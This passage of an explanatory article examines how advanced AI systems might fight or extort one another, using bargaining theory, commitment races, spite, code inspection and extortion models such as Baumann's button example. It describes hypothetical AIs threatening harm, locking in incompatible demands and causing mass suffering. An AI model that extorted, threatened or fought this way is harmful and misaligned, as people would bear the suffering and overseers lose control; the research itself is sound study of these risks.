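# Conflict and extortion among advanced AI systems as a source of both extinction and suffering

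## What is meant by conflict, extortion, extinction risk and suffering risk

An advanced AI system is an AI able to plan, negotiate and act in ways that could change the course of civilisation. Several such systems may exist at once, backed by different companies or states and pursuing different aims. Their dealings with one another could then go wrong much as those between states have, through failed negotiations, threats and wars. Some researchers argue that such a failure could kill everyone. Others argue that it could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, and a fair number believe both. How closely the two risks are related depends a good deal on definitions, which researchers have not always agreed on.

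### Extinction risk and suffering risk

Extinction risk is the risk that some event wipes out humanity. It is narrower than existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 to cover both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential. A tyranny that kept humanity poor and ignorant forever would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but not an extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of technical research directions, concentrates on extinction because it is relatively concrete and most people can agree that it matters.

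A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an event that causes suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Suffering could reach that scale because, if people or machines settle other star systems, their numbers could far exceed the present population of Earth. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, adds that many of these beings might be digital minds, which run on computers, though philosophers dispute whether such minds could suffer.

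An s-risk can count as a kind of existential risk under Bostrom's definition, since a future full of misery has lost its potential. LessWrong's wiki entry *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* classes it that way. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) objects that this lumps together two things that many people would rank very differently. The distinction is sound, though the Center has an interest in it as a research group devoted to reducing s-risks.

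If two AI-run militaries fought a war that killed every human within days, and the machines then broke down and nothing replaced them, the result would be extinction. The last days would be dreadful, but no one would be left to suffer afterwards. For the opposite case, the Center imagines a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy individuals in which some event creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones. Civilisation as a whole flourishes and only about one in ten billion individuals is unhappy, but the unhappy outnumber the people alive today by a factor of about a million billion.

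Extinction and suffering can also happen together. An AI that had displaced humanity might still cause suffering by running sentient minds as workers or simulating Earth's history for research.

### How much suffering counts

Researchers at first set the threshold for an s-risk relative to past suffering. In the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala, then with the Foundational Research Institute, gave the older definition as severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far.

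This threshold is problematic because a large future could easily cross it, as readers pointed out in comments on the preface to a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk. One imagined the science fiction of the 1950s come true, with a slightly more competent humanity spread over many Earth-like planets. With enough planets, total suffering would vastly exceed everything in Earth's history, even if no single planet were worse than Earth is now. Another reader supposed that an intergalactic civilisation used 0.01% of its resources to run programs that contain suffering, such as nature simulations or extremely realistic video games, which would also cross the threshold.

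The Center was already reconsidering its wording and later replaced it. The revised definition requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering, which is the average of the suffering in each possible future, weighted by that future's probability. This average counts only suffering that intelligent life from Earth may be able to influence, so suffering in an unreachable galaxy does not raise the threshold.

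Suppose, for illustration, that all the suffering in Earth's history amounts to one unit, and that the expected suffering in the future is a million units. An event that adds a thousand units is an s-risk under the older definition. It probably isn't one under the revised definition, because it adds only 0.1% to the suffering we should already expect.

The revised definition also has a problem, because the expected suffering against which it measures an event includes the event's own contribution. Let *b* be the suffering in a world without the event, *d* the suffering the event would add and *p* its probability. Expected suffering is then *b* + *pd*. If the event happens, suffering exceeds the expected level by (1 − *p*)*d*, which approaches zero as the event becomes certain, so a nearly certain catastrophe would not count as an s-risk. The natural fix is to compare *d* itself with *b* +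 *pd*, since their ratio does not approach zero as the event becomes certain. But whether one event counts as an s-risk would still depend on beliefs about other events. Someone who comes to think that a second, far worse event is likely must raise their estimate of expected suffering, and the first event may then no longer count as an s-risk, even though nothing about it has changed.

The definition of an s-risk is better at indicating the kind of outcome meant than at deciding whether a particular outcome qualifies, but the choice between its two versions affects how likely s-risks seem. Under the older version, an s-risk requires little more than a very large future that still contains some suffering, which anyone who expects humanity to settle space should think fairly probable. Under the revised version, an outcome qualifies only if its suffering stands out against an already large background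 amount. Sotala reported that some people at his institute thought extreme suffering might be even more probable than extinction, whereas DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Both could be right, because Sotala was using the older threshold and DiGiovanni is writing about the worst cases under the newer one.

The same confusion appeared in the comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, wrote that there were few plausible paths to s-risks, because an amoral AI has little reason to prefer that humans suffer rather than not exist. When another reader replied with the video-game example, the reviewer narrowed the claim to the biggest s-risks, those involving "widespread optimization for suffering". This narrower class is the relevant one for questions about conflict, and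 the revised definition fits it more closely.

### Suffering on purpose, by accident and in nature

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Agential suffering is caused on purpose, for example out of sadism, hatred or a wish for revenge. Incidental suffering is a by-product of something else an agent wants. Factory farming causes suffering in this way, because farmers want to produce meat cheaply and the cheapest method makes animals suffer. Baumann does not count factory farming itself as an s-risk, because he requires suffering several orders of magnitude beyond today's. Natural suffering occurs without a powerful agent causing it. An example would be wild animals starving and preying on one another on a great many planets. Baumann finds this possibility less worrying than the others, since nobody has found any sign of life elsewhere.

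We can distinguish agential from accidental suffering by asking whether the agent's plan would still work without the suffering. A scientist who simulates sentient creatures to learn about evolution would lose nothing if the creatures felt no pain. A torturer's plan would fail, and so would the plan of an agent that uses the prospect of torture as a threat. Suffering from a threat is therefore agential even when the agent that carries it out takes no pleasure in it. DiGiovanni classifies it the same way, noting that AIs that fail to compromise may create something terrible as a tactic even though none of them wants harm for its own sake.

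War is harder to classify. Baumann lists large-scale warfare as an agential s-risk, partly because combatants suffer and partly because war encourages cruelty and tribal hatred. But much of the pain in a war is a side effect of trying to win it, so that part counts as accidental under the test of removing the suffering.

### Conflict, and who bears its cost

In ordinary speech, any clash of aims is a conflict. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* uses a narrower concept, costly conflict, which occurs when all parties prefer another outcome that was available to the one they got.

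Suppose two AI systems, A and B, dispute a stock of computer chips worth 100 to either of them. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting would make A lose 5 and B lose 40, whoever wins. If A wins, A ends up with 95 and B with minus 40. Both would have done better by splitting the chips without a fight, with 96 going to A and 4 to B. Another split would leave both better off than a fight that B wins. A bargaining breakdown is a failure to reach a deal when deals like these exist. Even very capable agents may suffer one, for instance because each hides its strength or cannot commit to keeping its word.

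Clifton's definition counts losses to the AIs, but people can lose from a conflict too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* uses "conflict" to mean conflict that is costly "by our lights", such as a war that destroys resources people would have put to good use. Usually both the AIs and people lose, but not always. If two AIs with aims alien to ours wasted resources fighting each other, and neither would have used those resources for anything people value, people would lose little as long as the fighting did not harm them.

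The reverse case, in which an AI has conflict-prone preferences, is more worrying. Clifton uses this term for preferences, such as spite, that make fighting more attractive relative to a deal. In the example, A can expect 45 from a fight (half of 100, less 5) and B can expect 10, so A should accept any share of the chips above 45, and B any share above 10. If A is somewhat spiteful, and counts each unit B holds as a loss of half a unit of its own, it will refuse any share below 60, including the even split it previously preferred to fighting. If A cares only about how little B gets, no deal that B would accept is good enough for A. A then loses nothing it cares about by fighting, but humans caught in the middle would still suffer the full harm.

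Clifton thinks preferences as extreme as pure spite are unlikely. But milder versions still reduce the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous.

Whether anyone wanted the conflict also matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk directs its technical work at conflict that none of the AIs' overseers would endorse after reflection, and sets aside wars that people knowingly order. An AI with intent alignment, meaning it tries to do what its overseers want, would try to fight a war they ordered, and might still blunder into one that no AI's overseers would endorse.

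### Extortion and what resembles it

Extortion means demanding a concession by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. Suppose A threatens to poison the water of a city that B protects unless B surrenders half its chips. A has no reason to poison the water except to influence B. A is the threatener, and B is the target because A seeks the concession from B. If B refuses and A poisons the water, that is an executed threat. B has little reason to give in unless it believes that A would carry out the threat, so a threatener benefits from a credible commitment, which binds it to a future action in a way that others can verify or have good reason to believe.

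Several ordinary moves in a negotiation resemble extortion. In hard bargaining, A might refuse to sell B electricity except at a very high price. If the talks fail, B is no worse off than if the two had never met. In a promise, A offers B a gain, such as ten chips for leaving a disputed site. If B refuses, it forgoes only the chips. In a warning, A tells B about harm that will follow from something A would do even if B did not exist. For example, A might be building a dam for its own power supply that will flood B's servers unless B moves them.

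Deterrence is harder to separate from extortion. Suppose A announces that if B attacks A's data centres, A will destroy B's. Once the attack has happened, retaliation may gain A nothing, so A is again threatening harm it would otherwise have no reason to inflict. The difference is that A wants B to leave things as they are, while an extortionist wants B to give something up. This distinction presupposes some agreement about the status quo. If A and B both claim the same data centres, each can regard its own threat as deterrence and the other's as extortion. Criminal law also works by threatening harm, and most people are glad of it because they accept the rules it protects. AI systems built by rival states may have no such shared rules.

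The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the broader term "strategic threats" and gives the Cold War, which was mostly a case of mutual deterrence, as its prime example. But it is particularly concerned about threats against altruistic values, which it suspects are among the largest sources of expected suffering.

### Where the idea came from

The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risks" (s-risks) in 2013. By 2017 reducing them was the main focus of the Foundational Research Institute, a forerunner of the Center, according to Max Daniel's talk, published as the Center's *S-risks* (2017). Conflict was at first one topic among many, and the 2016 essay on astronomical suffering has only one sentence on extortion between a compassionate faction and an uncompassionate one. Conflict became central with the research agenda on cooperation and conflict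 that the group began to publish in December 2019, which covered credible commitments, peaceful bargaining and the behaviour of human overseers. Two other agendas followed in 2020: *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, and a survey by Critch and Krueger on human survival. The Center cites both as work with motives other than s-risks, but it also counts the danger of large-scale conflict involving AI among the reasons for all three agendas.

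## Why rational agents fight when a deal would leave them all better off

War is destructive, so two sides that can roughly foresee the outcome should be able to agree on something close to it and avoid the damage. Yet wars happen, including some between governments that carefully weighed the consequences. Political scientists call this the inefficiency puzzle of war. Most thinking about conflict between advanced AI systems starts from the answer in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), an article about states.

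### The range of deals that beat fighting

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A should accept any share above 50 and B any share above 30, so every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than fighting for both of them.

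More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war to each side. Both sides then prefer a deal to war if A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, which is what the sides save by not fighting. Making one side stronger shifts the range but doesn't close it. If each side's cost were 0.1 and A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1, which is worse for B than if the sides were evenly matched, but just as wide.

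Several familiar explanations of war do not explain why both sides would pass up a better deal. One is that both sides expected to gain by fighting. In the example they expect to gain 50 and 30, but both would do better with a 60–40 split. Another is that no world government exists to punish states for using force. Fearon agrees that this matters, but it does not explain why two sides would choose something that leaves them both worse off. An explanation has to show what stops them from finding a deal in the range, or from keeping it.

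### Hidden strength and hidden resolve

One obstacle is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. Suppose A and B are contesting a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B has a secret defence and puts A's chance at 0.4. A expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war and won't accept less. B expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, so it will concede at most 50 to A. No split satisfies both. If they pooled what they know, they would arrive at a single estimate of A's chances, and a range of splits 20 wide would leave both better off than war.

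War can also occur when the two sides agree on who is stronger. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but A is unsure how much a war would hurt B. A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would cost B 30, in which case B would concede up to 90, and a 40% chance that it would cost B only 10, in which case B would concede up to 70. A gets 70 for certain if it demands 70, but can expect 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 if it demands 90, where 50 is its expected payoff from war. A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 40% chance of war.

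Fearon argues that A can't learn how much a war would hurt B just by asking, because B would say whatever led A to demand the least, true or not. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning did little to change German minds. A government can make its resolve believable by doing something a bluffer would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops, but this is convincing largely because it makes war more likely.

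An agent may also forgo a deal because reaching it would require revealing information that is more valuable kept secret. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise, and might have obtained better terms by convincing Russia that its estimate was too high. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

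Private information is a better explanation for why wars start than for why they last. After a few years of fighting, both sides in a civil war usually know each other's strength fairly accurately, yet many such wars continue. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds the case of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty about his demands had been the only obstacle, learning them should have led to a settlement.

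### Deals that one side would later break

Now suppose neither side has secrets, but the balance of power is about to change. The prize yields 100 in each of ten periods, and whoever wins a war takes all the income from then on. B's chance of winning is 0.4 today and will fall to 0.1 after the first period, perhaps because A is building a much larger computing cluster. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390.

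If B keeps the peace, A can hand over at most the first period's 100. After that, 900 remains, and A could expect 0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800 from a war over it. A will never settle for less than 800, which leaves at most 100 for B. Peace is worth at most 100 + 100 = 200 to B, so B attacks.

Both sides lose by fighting. If A gave B 40 in every period, B would receive 400 and A 600, compared with the 390 and 590 they can expect from war. A would promise this deal today, but from the second period on it could do better by breaking its promise, and B knows this. Any agent with A's aims would face the same temptation, so this commitment problem arises from the situation rather than from bad character.

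Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down in this way when power shifts, from one period to the next, by more than the sides would save by avoiding war. In the example, what A can secure by fighting jumps from 590 to 800, a shift of 210, while war wastes only 20. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.35, A could credibly offer it enough to keep the peace, but below about 0.31 it could not. Rapid change is therefore dangerous even when both sides see it coming. This matters for AI systems because software and hardware can improve much faster than a state can raise an army.

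As Fearon emphasises, B may have reason to attack now because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack. A may therefore have reason to limit its growth, or to share the source of its new strength, if B could verify that it had done so.

An advantage from striking first creates a similar difficulty. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks by surprise, but only 0.45 if B does. A then needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking, and B will concede at most 55, so no deal satisfies both. Repeated dealings don't solve this if the victim of a surprise attack does not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every stable deal between states. He thinks they more often narrow the range of stable deals, which makes other causes of war harder to overcome. AI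 systems able to disable a rival's computers within minutes might have an advantage large enough to rule out every stable deal.

Some prizes can't be divided. If either A or B must control the whole of a holy site, whoever is left with nothing would rather fight. Fearon counted indivisible stakes as a third possible explanation for war, but not a convincing one, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. They could also take turns or draw lots. Powell argues that indivisibility doesn't explain war at all. A lottery that gives the site to A with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for each than fighting. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing, and a war is still worth 50 to it. This too is a commitment problem, because the two sides have no way to bind the loser to the result.

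### Demands that cannot both be met

If many wars come from an inability to make binding promises, a technology for making them should help prevent war, but an agent could also use it to bind itself to a demand. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before discovering that their demands total 120%.

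Taking such a risk can be rational. Suppose the resource is worth 100, and a war would give each AI an even chance of winning all of it at a cost of 40, for an expected value of 10. If neither AI commits itself, they split the resource equally. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other settles for 40. If both do, they fight. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B has already committed. A can expect 60 − 50*q* if it commits and 50 − 10*q* if it stays flexible, so committing is better whenever *q* is below 0.25. If both AIs put the chance at 10%, both will commit and they will go to war, even though each thought war was unlikely.

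Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents that judge actions only by their consequences are generally tempted to commit early. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to yield, and will yield to others who have credibly committed themselves. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to do this first, and if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

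Committing "first" here means committing before learning about the other agent's commitments, even if it is not earlier in time. Agents that can predict one another may influence each other in this way before they meet.

AIs that want to be fair can still fight if they have different standards of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that resolve to punish bullies but have adopted different standards for what counts as bullying. The standards could be two well-known rules for fair division. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side a gain in proportion to the most it could gain from a deal. Suppose the AIs have 100 chips to share, B has enough power to run only 50 of them, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution gives each AI 50 chips. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and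 B about 33, because A could use twice as many. Now suppose A favours Kalai–Smorodinsky, B favours Nash, and each has bound itself to fight rather than take less than its favoured rule allows. They will go to war over about 17 chips, and each will believe it is resisting a bully.

An AI clever enough to do much harm may also be clever enough to foresee this, yet it might still choose its commitments when it knows much less than it later will. Kokotajlo argues that every agent would benefit if all of them thought longer before committing, but each one gains by committing sooner, while it can still influence the others.

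A second objection is that people are subject to the same incentives and seldom fight to the death over them. Kokotajlo answers that few people can bind themselves to a lifelong vow at will, whereas an AI might do so by altering its code. He also expects reputation to restrain AIs less. A person knows that giving in to a schoolyard bully invites more bullying, but an AI may not believe that it lives among other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. This point seems to depend heavily on how many such agents there are. Kokotajlo calls his claims strong but weakly held, and says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. The example of the two 60% demands supports a more modest version of his claims, since it requires only some delay in verification and some error in each side's estimate of the other.

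### Does this cover every cause?

Clifton combines these mechanisms in a taxonomy of the causes of costly conflict between rational agents. He believes the taxonomy is exhaustive apart from a few implausible cases. An agent is rational here if it maximises expected utility given its beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

His argument begins with agents that have no secrets. A 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues applies when such agents can draw lots together and make conditional commitments, such as a promise to keep a deal if the other side has bound itself to do the same. Any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee for itself is then attainable in equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing its strategy while the others kept to theirs. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must be unable to make such commitments or unable to draw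 lots together.

Agents with secrets could in principle reveal them, and the theorem would then apply. Secrets therefore make conflict unavoidable only if the agents cannot reveal them or have no incentive to.

In the remaining disputes, a good equilibrium exists but the agents miss it. They may coordinate on a worse equilibrium, which Clifton considers unlikely, or they may not be in equilibrium at all, like the two AIs that each demanded 60%. He adds one far-fetched possibility, that an agent refuses to cooperate because it suspects the other punishes cooperators. Fearon's account excludes miscoordination because he assumes that the sides will find a good equilibrium if one exists.

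Clifton acknowledges that his argument is informal. It also treats indivisible stakes inconsistently. His appendix lists them as a cause of inefficient conflict when drawing lots is impossible, but he writes in a footnote that a war over them would not be inefficient for the agents. Powell's treatment is tidier, and the rest of the taxonomy does not depend on the difference between the two.

A more important limit is that "rational" excludes leaders who misjudge a war despite having the information to judge it correctly, and leaders who start a war whose harms fall on other people. Fearon set both cases aside to isolate his puzzle, but an AI, or the people who give it orders, could fail in the same ways. We also can't infer from a list of possible causes how often they operate. In *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions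 are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out is close to random. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for matching remedies to causes than for estimating how likely AI systems are to fight.

### How preferences narrow the range

We have assumed so far that each side cares only about its own share. Conflict-prone preferences such as spite narrow the range of deals both sides would accept. In the dispute over computer chips, the prize is worth 100, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and each side loses 10 by fighting. If only A is spiteful, its spite can raise the minimum it will accept from 50 towards 70, the most that B will concede. Some room for a deal remains unless A cares only about B's losses.

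When both sides are spiteful, much less spite is enough to remove the advantage of peace. If each side counts a unit gained by the other as half a unit lost to itself, the range of splits both accept shrinks to about 57 to 63, a third of its original width. If each counts it as a full unit lost, A demands at least 60 and B concedes at most 60, so only one split remains, and neither side prefers it to war. This is still short of the pure spite that Clifton considers unlikely.

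A taste for risk has a similar effect. Suppose the value of a share to A is proportional to its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. War is still worth 50 to A, since A gets either everything or nothing, but A would now need a share of about 71 to match that, and B will concede at most 70. Powell's lottery works here too. Giving A a 0.6 chance at the whole prize, without a war, is better for both sides than fighting, provided that the loser accepts the result.

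Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept any settlement other than the one they prefer. Two such agents with different preferences behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one.

AI systems could acquire preferences like these in training. If developers keep the AI that scores highest relative to its opponents, an AI can do well by giving up some of its own score to lower theirs by more. Biologists have proposed that spite evolved in animals under similar pressure. An AI could also acquire these preferences by misreading people's motives. If it learns what people want by watching them negotiate, it might see someone reject a good offer because they wrongly believe that one side can gain only what the other loses. It might then conclude that the person enjoys the other side's loss.

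### Could AIs avoid conflict by inspecting one another?

States cannot let others inspect their leaders' minds, but AI systems consist of code and numbers that another system might be able to read. AI systems may also be able to copy themselves. These differences are the main reason to think that sufficiently capable AIs would avoid the bargaining failures that lead states to war.

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitments from Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced program equilibrium in 2004. In Tennenholtz's setting, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. A player can submit a program that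 cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

Exact matching is brittle because two programs written with the same intentions may differ by a single character. Later designs don't need identical code. They cooperate when they can prove that the other program will too, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that they can still be exploited.

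AIs need another way to deal with secrets, because an AI may be unwilling to show its code to a rival that could exploit what it finds. Sometimes AIs will reveal their strength voluntarily. If they can prove how strong they are, the strongest will do so to get better terms. Any AI that stays silent then looks weaker, which gives the next strongest a reason to reveal its strength, and so on. This process, known as unravelling, stops if the proof would also expose a vulnerability. For example, an AI might want to prove that it would win 80% of the time but be unable to do so without revealing how its secret weapon works.

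DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, model agents that avoid this problem by disclosing private information only if the other agent has bound itself to a particular agreement, which can include not exploiting what it learns. They prove that under certain conditions such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator, and they construct programs that implement this kind of disclosure. In practice, each AI might send a copy of itself to a sealed computer, where the copies would inspect each other and report back only the terms of a deal. In the earlier example, where A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put A's chance at 0.4, the copies might establish that the true figure is 0.6. The sealed computer would then announce a split that gives A between 50 and 70, without revealing either side's private information.

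Clifton suggests that rivals could address the problem of shifting power by jointly building a successor AI whose goal is to carry out their treaty. It could give B its 40 in every period, whatever A later preferred. The successor would have to be strong enough to resist A, and both parties would need to be sure of what they had built.

These methods would remove most of the causes described so far if they worked perfectly and were available from the start, but Clifton gives several reasons to doubt that they would be. An AI may need time and computing power to make itself transparent or to build a transparent successor, and it may fall behind a rival that skips this work. The pressure to skip it should be greatest early on, when several AI systems are improving quickly and a short lead could decide which one dominates.

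An AI may also be able to start a devastating cyberwar years before it can interpret another AI's inner workings or design a successor that reliably keeps a treaty. During those years, it would be little better than a human government at solving the problems that cause wars, and could do at least as much damage.

Some limits on verification may be permanent. A large, complex system's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that it can only be determined by running simulations that take a lot of computing power. It may also be hard to check that the code being shown is the code that controls the system. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that, in practice, the parties may be unable to inspect a program fully, and its owner may change it after the inspection.

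According to Clifton, better but imperfect tools for commitment and disclosure would not necessarily help, because more credible commitments could encourage agents to threaten each other more often and increase the total harm. As a toy example, suppose that a threatener carries out the threat with probability *c* if the target refuses, and that targets, knowing this, give in with the same probability. The share of threats that end in harm is then *c*(1 − *c*). This is zero when nobody can commit, because all threats are empty, and also when commitment is perfect, because every target gives in. Raising *c* from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the share from 9% to its maximum of 25%, even before counting any additional threats that the greater credibility encouraged.

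The calculation shows only that such an effect is possible, since its result comes from the assumption about how targets respond. Clifton's own evidence is not much stronger, because he only refers in a footnote to internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk and gives no details. Still, the general worry does not depend on that modelling. In the example with the 60% demands, two AIs unable to make commitments would have split the resource equally. They went to war because each could make an unconditional commitment that the other could verify only after a delay.

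Incompatible commitments are also the cause of conflict that is hardest to remove through inspection, because an agent has to choose some of its commitments before it knows what the others have chosen. Transparency may even increase the pressure to commit before looking. An online essay from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, recommended that an AI resist another's influence by declining to simulate it until its own commitment is in place. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, leaving a narrower claim that if two commitments overlap slightly, the proposed method can keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

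Clifton suggests building fallbacks into the commitments. Two AIs could each add a clause saying that if their demands are incompatible, they will use a second bargaining procedure, and a third if they disagree about the second. Safe Pareto improvements are a more developed version of this idea. *Boomerang*, a proposal from a research training programme, would instead impose a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding. At the end of that period, each party could confirm or withdraw its commitment in light of what the others had decided. Two AIs that had both demanded 60% could then back down, but only if both had adopted the protocol before making their demands. An AI that expects its rivals to wait also has a reason not to wait itself.

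## How extortion works and why threats are sometimes carried out

In the disputes described so far, each side had some claim to a prize, and the harm came from fighting over it. An extortionist instead threatens to cause harm unless the target meets its demands. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so executed threats are puzzling in much the same way as wars.

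### Alice's button

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann supposes that Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and care only about their own expected wealth. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her $500. She will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Bob loses $1,000 for certain if he pays, and $10,000 if he refuses and Alice presses the button. He should therefore pay if he thinks the probability that she will press it after a refusal is above 10%. This threshold, the demand divided by the threatened harm, is Bob's critical risk. The idea goes back to *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a reprint of a 1959 lecture, in which a victim chooses whether to comply or resist and a threatener chooses whether to punish resistance. To succeed, the threatener has to make the victim believe that the risk of punishment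 is greater than the victim's critical risk.

Alice has a threshold too. Suppose she always presses the button after a refusal. She gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is profitable on average if he pays more than one time in three.

Now suppose Alice threatens many people in Bob's position and 80% of them pay. She makes an average of $700 per threat. The other 20% refuse, and each refusal destroys $10,500, including her own loss, so the expected destruction is 0.2 × $10,500 = $2,100 per threat. If only a third of them paid, Alice would just break even, and each threat would destroy $7,000 on average.

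When a target pays, $1,000 changes hands and nothing is destroyed. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) points out that someone who makes a promise has to keep it if it works, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. A successful threat may therefore require nothing of Alice beyond making it. Bob still loses money, which may finance further extortion, but the great harm comes from threats that fail and that Alice then carries out.

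Changing one feature of the example at a time shifts the two thresholds:

| Version of the example | Risk of execution above which Bob pays | Share of targets who must pay for Alice to profit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 33% |
| Alice demands $10 | 0.1% | 98% |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 90% | 5% |
| Pressing the button costs Alice $5,000 | 10% | 83% |
| Bob will retaliate, destroying $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own | 9% | 71% |

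A small demand is easy to meet but hardly worth making if Alice has to carry out her threat when targets refuse. A large demand can be worthwhile even if few targets pay, but few will. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the same tension between states, where demanding larger concessions carries a greater risk of war. The retaliation in the last row comes from Baumann's companion essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*. It more than doubles the share of targets who must pay for the threat to be worthwhile, which should discourage Alice from making it. But if she threatens anyway and Bob refuses, the two of them destroy $13,500 instead of $10,500.

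Baumann reduces the example to three ratios and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that extortion works well only if all three favour the threatener. The first does if Alice's possible gain exceeds her possible loss. The second does if Bob would lose less by paying than the further amount he would lose if he refused and Alice pressed the button. The third does if the button would hurt Bob more than it would hurt Alice.

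The last condition follows from the other two. If the demand is more than Alice would lose through the threat and less than half of what Bob would lose, then Bob would lose more than twice as much as Alice. The condition is also not strictly necessary. Schelling notes that a threat to smash an old car with a new one may succeed if the owner of the old car believes it.

### How much harm to threaten

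If Alice were certain that Bob would pay, she would lose nothing by threatening something far worse than the loss of his money. The possibility of refusal gives her a reason to threaten less. Suppose 20% of targets will always refuse, and the other 80% will pay as long as the risk exceeds 10%. Alice could bind herself to a lottery with only an 11% chance of pressing the button after a refusal. The same 80% would pay, but expected destruction would fall from $2,100 to about $230 per threat, and her average profit would rise from $700 to $789. Schelling works out the general case and shows that threatening a smaller punishment for certain has much the same effect.

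A purely selfish extortionist therefore has some reason for restraint, but only a weak one if it loses little by carrying out the threat. Here restraint is worth $89 to Alice, and it would be worth nothing if pressing the button cost her nothing. An AI that could cause suffering while losing almost nothing itself would have little incentive of this kind to moderate its threats.

The calculation also assumes that targets either pay at an 11% risk or never pay, which Schelling calls a somewhat special assumption. If targets differ more gradually in how much risk they will bear, a greater threat makes more of them pay, and Alice may do better with the full threat.

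### Why threateners follow through

Threats can fail because threateners misread their targets. A target may care less about the threatened harm than most people do, or may never receive the threat. It may also have already committed to refusing, or be unable to do what the threatener asks.

Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, describes a very large case of misjudged resolve. Ellsberg took part in American policy-making during both the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the escalation in Vietnam in 1964–65. In Cuba, the Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles without endangering its survival, and the United States could plausibly destroy them if they stayed. The Soviet Union withdrew them in return for a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

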